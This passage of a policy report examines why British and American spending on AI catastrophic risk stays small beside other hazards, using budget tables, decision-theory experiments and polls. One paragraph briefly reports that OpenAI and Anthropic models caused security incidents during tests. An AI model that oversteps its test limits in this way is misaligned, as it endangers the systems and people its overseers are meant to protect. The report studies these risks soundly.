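Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. According to Transformer, the bill offered $20 million because a procedural rule caps what such a bill can authorize at that amount. The committee's chairman also supported a higher figure. The $20 million therefore doesn't show how dangerous the committee thinks AI is.

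### Philanthropists and companies

Philanthropists paid for much of the early work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million went toward reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The largest donor since then has been Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (Stephen McAleese, 2023) put its AI safety grants at about $46 million for 2023. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy offered $40 million in a single call for technical research. Such estimates count grants by their stated purpose, including grants for policy research and for training people who want to enter the field. They leave out government and company budgets.

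In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company OpenAI, pledged $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", a newer commitment that could far exceed these sums. It set no deadline and did not say how it would divide the money between the two, so the pledge can't be converted into a yearly figure for AI safety.

The leading AI companies don't publish comparable accounts of their safety spending, and their promises of computing power have not reliably shown what safety teams receive. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. In 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, *Fortune* reported that it had never received that much.

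Total spending can also be estimated from the number of people in the field. McAleese found about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research. If each cost an average of $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $330 million a year. That average is a guess, and the estimate leaves out computing, which can be the larger expense in technical work, but the total is probably in the hundreds of millions of dollars rather than the tens of billions. The estimate overlaps with the grants and public budgets above, which pay some of these salaries.

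Companies' spending on AI safety is hard to estimate mainly because it is unclear what to count. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do something dangerous but also easier to sell. AI Impacts' definition of safety research excludes anything that improvements in capability would have achieved anyway, but a company's accountants have no way to separate this out, and its publicists have a reason to count more work as safety research.

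AISI runs the Alignment Project, which uses public and private money to fund research on making AI act as people intend. It has over £27 million for some 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Adding the full £27 million to a total that already includes OpenAI's contribution would count that contribution twice.

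Britain's new biosecurity laboratory relies much more heavily on companies. The government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The Cabinet Office describes the total as up to £300 million in backing. But credits can cost a company much less than their face value, and the laboratory can't use them to pay salaries.

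### Safety spending beside investment in AI

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. That is roughly 8,000 times the combined annual cost of the British and American testing institutes, which is about $90 million (£60 million for the British institute and $10 million for the American one).

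That ratio shows how small the two institutes are compared with the industry they examine. The difference may matter in practice because companies can offer researchers far higher salaries, and a testing institute needs enough computing power to run the models it tests.

Comparing capital spending on AI with spending on safety is less useful for judging whether safety gets too little money. Capital spending pays for buildings and chips that last for years, and much of it would serve ordinary cloud computing, advertising and video even if nobody were trying to build AGI. Safety research needs people more than buildings, so even a well-funded program could be tiny by comparison.

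The ratio also compares spending by groups with different motives. Shareholders fund data centers because they expect a return, while a government that doubled its safety budget would earn no revenue from it. Companies might invest just as much even if every minister believed that AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the gap isn't evidence of what ministers believe.

A government's spending on AI risk is better compared with its spending on promoting AI, because the same officials decide both. In Britain's 2025 Spending Review, AISI received £240 million, or 12%, of the £2 billion for the government's plan to expand the use of AI. In July 2026, the American government pledged $5 billion to promote AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). CAISI's $10 million is 0.2% of that. The American percentage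 is rougher, because the pledge has no stated period and draws on existing agencies such as NASA.

### Whether money follows likelihood

If budgets for AI risk are small because officials think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, one would expect more likely disasters to receive more money. Spending on five other hazards provides a rough test of this explanation.

Probabilities for different catastrophes come from different kinds of evidence. NASA's planetary defense office estimates that an asteroid at least 140 meters across, large enough to devastate a region, strikes the Earth about once in 20,000 years. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani et al., 2021) used four centuries of outbreaks to estimate a chance of about 2% a year of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. *Huge volcanic eruptions* (Cassidy and Mani, 2022) gives a one-in-six chance this century of a magnitude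 7 eruption, the size of Tambora in 1815.

No such records exist for nuclear war or engineered pathogens on a catastrophic scale. In the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated the chance that each would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. For nuclear war, the median was 4% among superforecasters and 8% among specialists. For engineered pathogens, which include accidental releases as well as weapons, it was 0.8% and 3%. If p is the chance over n years and the danger is the same every year, the yearly chance is

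1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

With p = 4% and n = 78, this gives about 0.05% a year. The median estimate among LEAP's experts in 2026 was a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which the same formula converts to about 0.07% a year.

The table includes only American budgets so that it compares the choices of one government. The figures come from NASA's fiscal 2025 request and Congress's fiscal 2024 appropriations, except the AI figure, which is for fiscal 2026. All except CAISI's are rounded.

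| Hazard | Yearly probability | Source of estimate | US budget | Source of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 | 2% | Marani and colleagues | $1 billion for developing vaccines and drugs | Health appropriations |
| Magnitude 7 eruption | 0.18% | Cassidy and Mani | Under $40 million for monitoring volcanoes | Interior appropriations |
| Nuclear war that kills over 10% of humanity | 0.05–0.11% | XPT | $2.6 billion for nonproliferation | Energy appropriations |
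| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 0.07% | LEAP | Up to $10 million for CAISI | Roll Call |
| Engineered pathogen that kills over 10% of humanity | 0.01–0.04% | XPT | $825 million for buying medical countermeasures | Health appropriations |
| Asteroid at least 140 meters across | 0.005% | NASA | $275 million for planetary defense | NASA request |

Money does not follow likelihood closely here. A magnitude 7 eruption is more than thirty times as likely as the asteroid strike, yet volcano monitoring gets about a seventh as much. One can measure the overall agreement by ranking the six hazards by probability and again by budget. If d is the difference between a hazard's two ranks and n is the number of hazards, the rank correlation is

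1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The rank correlation equals 1 when the two orders match and is close to zero when they are unrelated. Using the midpoint of each range, it is about 0.26, which could easily be chance with only six hazards.

A sensible government would also consider how many people each disaster would kill. The World Health Organization estimates that there were 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, so a 2% yearly chance of a similar pandemic means about 300,000 expected deaths a year. Taking a tenth of humanity as 800 million people, the forecasters' figures imply at least 400,000 to 900,000 expected deaths a year from nuclear war, about 550,000 from AI and 80,000 to 300,000 from engineered pathogens. Tambora killed tens of thousands of people, but even if the eruption and the asteroid each killed a million, expected deaths would be about 1,800 a year from the eruption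 and 50 from the asteroid.

The budgets look much less arbitrary when the hazards are ranked by expected deaths and by funding. Among the five hazards other than AI, nuclear war, pandemics and engineered pathogens rank first, second and third on both lists, and only volcanoes and asteroids change places. The rank correlation for those five is 0.9. Adding AI lowers it to about 0.37, because AI is second in expected deaths and last in funding.

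This suggests that AI is a special case and that governments aren't simply indifferent to improbable disasters, but the evidence is weak because it covers only five hazards and the choice of budget lines affects their order. It also doesn't refute the common explanation, because the calculation uses the experts' probabilities. An official who thought an AI catastrophe a thousand times less likely would find $10 million proportionate.

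### Why the comparison is rough

Spending differs partly because it is clearer what to buy for some risks than for others. A telescope that finds a dangerous asteroid decades ahead gives engineers time to deflect it, and NASA showed in 2022 that a spacecraft could change an asteroid's orbit. Health departments can order vaccines and protective equipment. Governments can pay for tests of AI systems, but finding a dangerous tendency doesn't remove it. Obernolte's uncertainty about what the center needed partly reflects this problem. Volcanoes are a mixed case. Nobody can stop a large eruption, but the global monitoring system that Noy and Uher describe would be worth far more than it costs.

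Spending on a danger might also be easier to justify when people can measure how often it occurs. Geologists can count craters and date layers of ash, but people who forecast AI catastrophes have no such record. This can't be the deciding factor, though, because nonproliferation gets the most money in the table even though nobody can measure the yearly chance of nuclear war. Volcano monitoring still gets little, despite fairly good estimates of the rate of large eruptions.

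Nuclear and biological budgets also have purposes besides preventing the worst case. The nonproliferation program would be worth having even if the only danger were a single stolen bomb. Countermeasures against biological weapons protect the armed forces as well as civilians, and part of the $825 million is for chemical and radiological attacks. Britain's 2023 biological security strategy put government spending in that area at about £1.5 billion a year, more than twenty times AISI's budget, but this figure covers natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks together. *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report July 2025 July 2026* lists the opening of a Moderna vaccine factory as one of the year's achievements, and that factory would make vaccines in an ordinary winter as well as help in an attack with a pathogen designed by AI.

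The total also depends heavily on which spending is counted. If deterrence prevents nuclear war, as its supporters believe, the budget for preventing one should include the American arsenal, which costs tens of billions of dollars a year. Opponents of nuclear weapons would say that this spending adds to the danger. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, CAISI's budget understates what the federal government spends on AI risk, because other American agencies also pay for research on reliable and secure AI. Even if the true figure were ten times CAISI's budget, it would be lower than every other figure in the table except the one for volcanoes.

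Spending can also lower the probability listed beside it, so a table like this can make a successful program look like an overreaction to a small risk. Astronomers have now found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer across, and none of these is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The remaining danger from large asteroids is therefore much lower than the historical rate of impacts would suggest.

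### Before and after a disaster

In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. A committee of the House of Representatives immediately told NASA to plan a search for large objects that might hit our planet. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of those at least a kilometer across within ten years. Although the comet had made the danger visible, the program was still getting only about $4 million a year as late as 2009.

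The program's budget rose from about $6 million in 2010 to $20 million in 2012, after President Barack Obama proposed sending astronauts to an asteroid. In February 2013 an object about 20 meters across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and some 1,500 people needed medical treatment, mostly for cuts from broken glass. The budget doubled to $40 million in 2014. By 2019 planetary defense was receiving $150 million, much of it for the spacecraft that later struck an asteroid. The 2025 request was $275 million, mostly for a new space telescope.

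Chelyabinsk therefore explains only part of the increase. It changed scientists' estimates as well as the public mood. In a 2013 paper in *Nature*, Brown and colleagues concluded that objects tens of meters across might hit the Earth several times as often as telescope surveys had suggested. Spending on asteroids rose over the same years that astronomers were ruling out more of the danger from the largest ones.

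Pandemic spending has risen more sharply. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center in Seattle, estimated that donors spent $374 million in 2019 on preparing poorer countries for pandemics, less than 1% of all health aid. Researchers and intelligence agencies had warned of a pandemic for years. After COVID-19 arrived, Congress provided about $4.6 trillion for relief and recovery in the United States alone.

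Pandemic preparation received much less money. The White House proposed a program of $65 billion over seven to ten years in September 2021, but Congress funded only a small part of it. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. Donors set up a Pandemic Fund that year and initially gave it about $2 billion, less than a fifth of the estimated need for one year. In August 2025 the US health department ended 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million.

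Marani and colleagues expected severe epidemics to become more frequent in the coming decades, so their estimate did not justify this retreat. Opposition to mRNA vaccines helps explain the cancellation in 2025, but Congress had already declined to fund most of the White House's program while COVID-19 was still killing large numbers of Americans. After a disaster, spending on relief rises immediately and enormously, while spending on prevention rises by a smaller amount that may not last.

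A disaster that kills few people can still lead to large government spending if it is frightening enough. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Three years later Congress created Project BioShield, the program that the $825 million in the table funds, and gave it $5.6 billion for its first ten years.

AI funding in Britain is beginning to follow the same pattern. The ministry's October 2025 plan kept AISI's budget flat, although surveys had long reported a serious chance of catastrophe. The additional £120 million came a year later, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during tests, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.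 Well-known researchers had also issued stark warnings in September. The timing doesn't show which of these events influenced the decision, and AISI had also been gaining support in less dramatic ways, such as techUK's request for more AISI funding in its Budget submission.

The common explanation could fit all of these cases if each event made officials think a disaster more likely, but that would still leave the size of the response unexplained. COVID-19 proved that a pandemic could kill millions and halt the world economy, yet the United States then funded only a small fraction of its own preparedness plan.

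### Two governments with the same forecasts

British and American officials can read the same expert surveys, their AI testing institutes have agreed to share research, and companies let both institutes examine new models. Yet Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does, with an economy roughly one-eighth the size. As a share of national income, it spends about sixty times as much. The bill to authorize $20 million a year for the American institute would halve that ratio, but only if Congress also appropriated the money and Britain's budget stayed at £60 million.

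Published forecasts can't explain a gap of this size by themselves. American officials may have given the same reports less weight than British officials did, but the events of 2026 make it hard to believe that this is the main reason. The White House took model evaluation seriously enough that its cyber director and the Treasury secretary sought more control over it, and in June the government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before the suspension but had little influence on the decision.

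The two institutes also have very different standing. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with Britain's national cyber security agency. CAISI is a civilian unit inside a standards body, in a department whose main task is to promote economic growth. Its supporters include OpenAI, which has urged policymakers to give it more money. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models and hinder innovation. An official can share his concern that testing could hold back AI development without having any view on how likely a catastrophe is.

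American security agencies may be doing some of this work out of public view, in which case the real difference between American and British spending is smaller than the published budgets suggest. The United States can also act on AI risk without spending much. An order restricting access to a model costs the government almost nothing, although it may cost the company a great deal. Britain has few of the companies that build the most advanced models and less power to give them orders, so one of its few ways to influence them is to fund a testing institute they find useful.

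## How people judge unlikely disasters

In experiments, people sometimes ignore a small chance of disaster and sometimes pay far more to avoid it than the odds seem to justify. Either reaction could affect budgets for AI risk. Officials who treat small chances as zero may disregard the LEAP experts' estimate of a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. If officials overreact to small chances instead, they should budget generously for AI risk, and something else must explain why the budgets in Britain and the United States are small.

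### Giving small chances too much weight

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles when they know the odds. It assumes that people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a loss with probability p has the weight

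w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

If δ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ at 0.69 from the choices of 25 graduate students. For a 1% chance of a loss, p^δ is about 0.0417 and (1 − p)^δ is about 0.9931. Their sum raised to the power 1/0.69 is about 1.051, so

w(0.01) = 0.0417 / 1.051 ≈ 0.040

People therefore choose as if a 1% chance of a loss were about 4%. By the same formula, they give too little weight to likely losses.

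| Probability of loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 17.0% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45.4% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 77.5% | 0.9 |

Another part of the theory offsets some of this overweighting. Doubling a loss makes it feel less than twice as bad, and Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a loss of x dollars counts as x^0.88. Someone with a 1% chance of losing $10,000 has an expected loss of $100. The decision weight alone would make her willing to pay nearly $400 for insurance. The full theory reduces this to about $255, which is still about two and a half times the expected loss.

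If this theory is right, people would take the danger from AI more seriously than the experts' numbers warrant. They would give the 5% chance by 2100 a weight of 11%, and the equivalent yearly chance of 0.07% a weight more than nine times the probability. The second weight is an extrapolation, because the lowest probability in the 1992 gambles was 1%.

A decision weight can differ from the probability a person believes, so someone can correctly say that the chance of a loss is 1% and still act as if it were 4%. People also misjudge how often rare things happen. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate the frequency of various causes of death. Participants overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They also judged some causes to be more frequent than others that kill equally often.

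### Treating small chances as zero

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper also described how people simplify gambles before comparing them, and may ignore a very unlikely outcome altogether. The paper therefore left the weighting curve undefined close to zero, where people might either ignore a chance or exaggerate it.

The best-known evidence that people ignore small chances comes from insurance experiments in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), by Paul Slovic and colleagues. Participants imagined drawing a ball from each of several urns, and they lost points if they drew a blue ball without insurance. One urn had one blue ball among 1,000, with a loss of 1,000 points. Another had 250 blue balls among 1,000, with a loss of four points for drawing any of them. The expected loss from every urn was one point, and so was the insurance premium. A cautious person should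 insure against the rare, large loss first, but participants bought more insurance against the small, likely losses.

*Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) reports the same pattern in a five-hour computer game about running a farm. Players chose crops, fertilizers and insurance, and their pay depended on their results. The research project also included interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. About half had disaster insurance. Many homeowners knew little about the insurance or the probability of a disaster. Many of the uninsured expected no federal help after a disaster, so expectations of government aid can't explain why those homeowners had no insurance.

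Slovic and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that the pain of a loss grows more slowly than its size, so a loss of 1,000 points feels less than 250 times as bad as a loss of 4 points. The other is that people don't protect themselves against dangers whose probability falls below a threshold. Kunreuther and Slovic defend the threshold on the grounds that people have only a "finite reservoir of concern", and anyone who worried about every remote danger would have no time for anything else.

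*Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) shows that a threshold can also result from the effort of finding out how likely a rare event is. Suppose a homeowner has a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of losing a $300,000 house, an expected loss of $60. Insurance at $50 would be a bargain. But if finding out the odds would take an afternoon, and the afternoon is worth more to her than she could hope to gain, she may sensibly never look into it. Estimates of the risk from AI are easy to find in published surveys, but it takes more effort to work out why the MIT panel's figures are so much higher than LEAP's, and a busy official may put off the whole subject.

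Whether a danger falls below the threshold depends on the period people consider. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of happening at least once in 25 years. Kunreuther and Slovic report that describing a risk over a longer period made laboratory participants more willing to insure. An official who ignores anything below 1% would dismiss the 0.07% chance of an AI catastrophe in one budget year but not the 5% chance by 2100.

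### Conflicting results and divided reactions

Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that people generally neglect rare losses. In *To Insure or not to Insure?*, Theil gave 118 students in Vienna similar choices, but stated the losses in money and the probabilities as losses per thousand. About 60% chose insurance against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000, and only 28% against a 1-in-4 chance of losing 400. Theil concluded that the use of urns and points in the original experiment had produced its result. In *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, Laury, McInnes and Swarthout also found that people bought more insurance against less likely losses when the expected loss and the insurer's markup stayed the same.

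People's reactions may also differ so much that the average means little. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) asked participants to bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was near the expected loss except at 1%, where some participants bid nothing and others bid far more. The researchers then raised the loss to $40, and participants remained divided over 50 rounds.

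An average can hide such a split. A 1% chance of losing $40 is an expected loss of 40 cents. If half the participants bid nothing and the other half bid $3.20, the average bid would be $1.60, four times the expected loss. That would match prospect theory's decision weight of 4%, even though no participant behaved as the theory describes.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports a similar division in an experiment with large sums at stake. Many people refused to pay anything for insurance, while many others offered surprisingly large amounts. People's worry explained their offers better than their estimates of the probability did. When the researchers left the probability vague, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more. Nobody can give an exact probability for an AI catastrophe, so this result suggests that the uncertainty should increase support for protection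 against one.

In these experiments, individuals, usually students, decide whether to protect their own money. A government has analysts, and its prevention budget may reduce the danger instead of only paying compensation. If ministers' reactions still vary as much as the participants' did, who the minister is could affect spending more than the forecast does.

### Learning from years without a disaster

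People who have read the odds may choose differently from those who have learned them by experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested this on 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half of them read a description of each gamble. The others saw two unlabeled buttons, and each button produced a random outcome from one of the gambles. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before making one choice for real money. The table gives four of the six problems.

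| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |

The third problem is like a decision about insurance, with a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a gamble with an expected loss of 3.2. Most students who read the odds accepted the certain loss, while most of those who pressed the buttons chose the gamble. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience makes people underweight rare events.

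One reason is that the students stopped sampling early. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, or about seven or eight times for each button, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its true probability would predict. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the prize.

Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that these small samples explain the discrepancy, so people don't undervalue rare events that they know about. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error is only part of the explanation. If Fox and Hadar are right, giving people the correct odds should stop them from undervaluing rare events, but experiments with repeated choices suggest that it may not. When people know that they can either lose 1 for certain or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing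 20, they tend to prefer the certain loss at first, but come to prefer the gamble within about five rounds of seeing the results.

Officials have much less experience with catastrophes than those students had with buttons. An official who works for 40 years has a 67% chance of never seeing a disaster that has a 1% chance each year. For a disaster with a yearly chance of 0.07%, the figure is 97%. Most officials' experience will therefore suggest that preparation was unnecessary, even if the forecasts are right. AI is also changing quickly, so a long run of years without an AI disaster is weak evidence about the danger from systems that nobody has built yet.

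### Vivid outcomes and large numbers of deaths

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on a frightening outcome and give little thought to how likely it is. He drew on a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. Probability affected the answers much more when the risk was losing $20, where the medians for the same chances were $1 and $18.

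Sunstein worried mainly that governments would do too much because frightened people would demand protection from terrible but very unlikely dangers. His account fits the American response to the anthrax letters of 2001 better than the small budgets for AI risk. It could also help explain those budgets if people find an AI catastrophe hard to picture. Either way, probability neglect would mean that raising an expert estimate from 5% to 10% makes little difference to public support.

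People also respond weakly to the number of lives at stake. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, participants stated how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. Their median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. They were therefore willing to pay about $1,100 per life when fewer people were threatened, but only $100 when more were. They may have been thinking about the proportion of people saved, which is a natural way to judge whether a program solves a problem. However, saving a life is worth no less because many other people are also in danger.

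If officials are also insensitive to scale, the huge death toll of an AI catastrophe will increase funding to address it by less than a calculation of expected deaths implies. But American budgets for nuclear war, pandemics and three other hazards follow expected deaths fairly closely, so officials must take some account of scale.

### How likely Americans think an AI catastrophe is

Many Americans say AI is likely to destroy humanity. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely this was "at some point in the future". Twenty percent said very likely and 34% said somewhat likely, or 53% together after rounding. "Somewhat likely" has no fixed numerical meaning, so some of these respondents may put the probability at one half or less. The question also offered no "not sure" option, whereas 13% chose that option when the same poll asked about AI's effect on humanity.

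Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control, so at least 24% must have called both likely. Only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not expect a mostly negative effect. Many people probably meant only that each prediction sounded possible.

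Other questions produce very different percentages. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), an article in the online magazine The Argument, reports a poll from May and June 2026 in which only 27% of 3,008 registered voters called extinction because of AI likely. Well-known researchers issued warnings that September, and Public First ran a poll for POLITICO a few days later. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post, reports that 63% of the 2,064 respondents to the Public First poll saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. The 63% isn't comparable with the earlier 53%, because a person can see a "moderate risk" of something she considers unlikely, so it doesn't establish the rise in belief that the post describes.

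The polls are still evidence against the claim that voters dismiss the danger. Even on the lowest of these figures, more than a quarter of American voters say extinction is likely, which is a stronger statement than the median AI researcher would make. When pollsters ask for numbers instead, the answers depend heavily on the format of the question, as shown by the near-millionfold difference in the 2023 study by Karger and colleagues.

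Voters' answers can't show what officials believe, but at least one very senior official has rejected the danger outright. SmarterArticles reports that when a journalist asked President Trump in September 2026 whether he was concerned about extinction, he said he was not, and that he was concerned about what would happen if the United States didn't win in AI. Two days later he said people were raising fears about things "that won't happen". These remarks directly support the common explanation, although a president may play down a danger for political reasons. Also, Congress had already set the American testing center's budget for the year when he made them.

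### When the public expects powerful AI

A person can think that AI will probably destroy humanity at some point and still see no urgency, because that point could be 200 years away. The public appears to expect slower progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median member of the public gave even odds that a model would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2037, seven years later than the median expert and nine years later than the median superforecaster.

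Compared with experts, the public also expects AI to have smaller effects but is more pessimistic about them. On the Technological Richter Scale, where electricity is at level 8, members of the public who answered both times gave AI an average rating of 7.18 in 2025 and 7.25 nine months later, still well below the experts' average. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with a majority of experts.

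Expecting AGI to arrive later could reduce people's support for spending now, even if they consider the danger real. The LEAP result is only indirect evidence of this, because its question was about software tasks and the public's forecast for the end of 2026 was close to the experts'. Many voters may never have thought about when AGI will arrive.

### Worry without votes

Worry about AI is widespread. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% thought it was that risky for the average American. In a YouGov survey, 41% were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, but this question would also cover nuclear weapons.

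Most Americans also want the government to do more to regulate AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% of adults thought it was not doing enough, up from 69% a year earlier. In a Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

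Far fewer people make AI a priority when they have to choose between issues. In the poll from The Argument, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, nearly all of them (25% of all voters) left it out of their top two. That means about 7% of those who considered extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. The percentages are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or smaller, but voters who think extinction is likely seem hardly any more likely to treat AI as a leading issue.

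A voter who can name only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care because they affect her now, and still support a larger budget for AI safety. The magazine's headline therefore goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". SmarterArticles similarly notes that AI was not among the 16 national problems in Gallup's March 2026 survey of what worries Americans, but that omission doesn't show that people aren't worried about AI.

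An official who neglects AI risk will lose few votes if hardly anyone chooses a candidate on that issue, whatever people say about extinction. Voters' priorities could change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion, on which polls did not show how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The magazine's poll found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers have had the most contact with AI. This is consistent with experience moving people more than descriptions of a future danger do, although those two industries may differ in other ways that matter to voters.

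People's experience of AI so far is mostly good. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 58% of adults had used a chatbot, and 85% of these users had found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. A chatbot user can have hundreds of harmless conversations, just as the students in Hertwig's experiment pressed a button several times without seeing the large loss. These conversations may make the danger seem remote, even though she can learn very little from them about what a far more capable system might do.

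### Changing people's minds

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether perceived risk and trust in institutions predict support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. The analysis accounted for political divisions, income, education and exposure to AI. Such a survey can establish a correlation, but it can't show that raising someone's estimate of the risk would change her policy views. For instance, a general dislike of technology might make her both see more danger and want more rules.

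The study of the Harvard audience comes closer, because it measured the same people's views twice. In March 2026 about 180 people attended a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered objections in a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote, compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event.

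Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 percentage points. Among the ten who described themselves as experts, it fell by four points, though only two of them changed their answer.

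The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority also rose, from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Overall agreement had little room to grow because the audience had chosen to attend. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. They could do so without giving up any other priority, and only 6% of voters later put AI among their top two issues.

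The event can't show that a higher estimate of the risk caused the increase in support, because Soares argued for both at once and there was no comparison group. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with him, even though they answered anonymously. People who raised their estimates tended to become more confident in them, but the study doesn't report a similar link between their estimates and their support for action.

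None of these polls or studies measures how much money people want the government to spend. Researchers could test this better by telling one randomly chosen group that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, telling another that they put it at 10%, and asking each group to divide a fixed budget between AI safety and other programs. If prospect theory is right, the decision weight in the 10% group would be about four times that in the 1% group. If people ignore risks below a threshold between 1% and 10%, the 1% group would give AI safety nothing and the 10% group might give it a good deal. If people neglect probability, the two groups would give about the same amount. A similar experiment could vary the expected date of AGI.

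## Why governments may not fund risks they acknowledge

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including Britain, China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Signing required little of these governments and didn't commit them to a particular probability, but it shows that they had considered the danger. Britain later planned a flat budget for its testing institute, and Congress gave the American center far less. If officials meant what they signed, something other than disbelief must have kept spending low.

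### Short careers and crowded agendas

In his chapter *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner complained that catastrophic risks got less attention than issues like the federal deficit and drug addiction. Nobody had estimated how much of the government's research budget, then about $120 billion a year, went to protection against them. There was a figure for defense against terrorists with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which rose from $571 million in 2002 to more than $2 billion in 2003, after the attacks of 2001.

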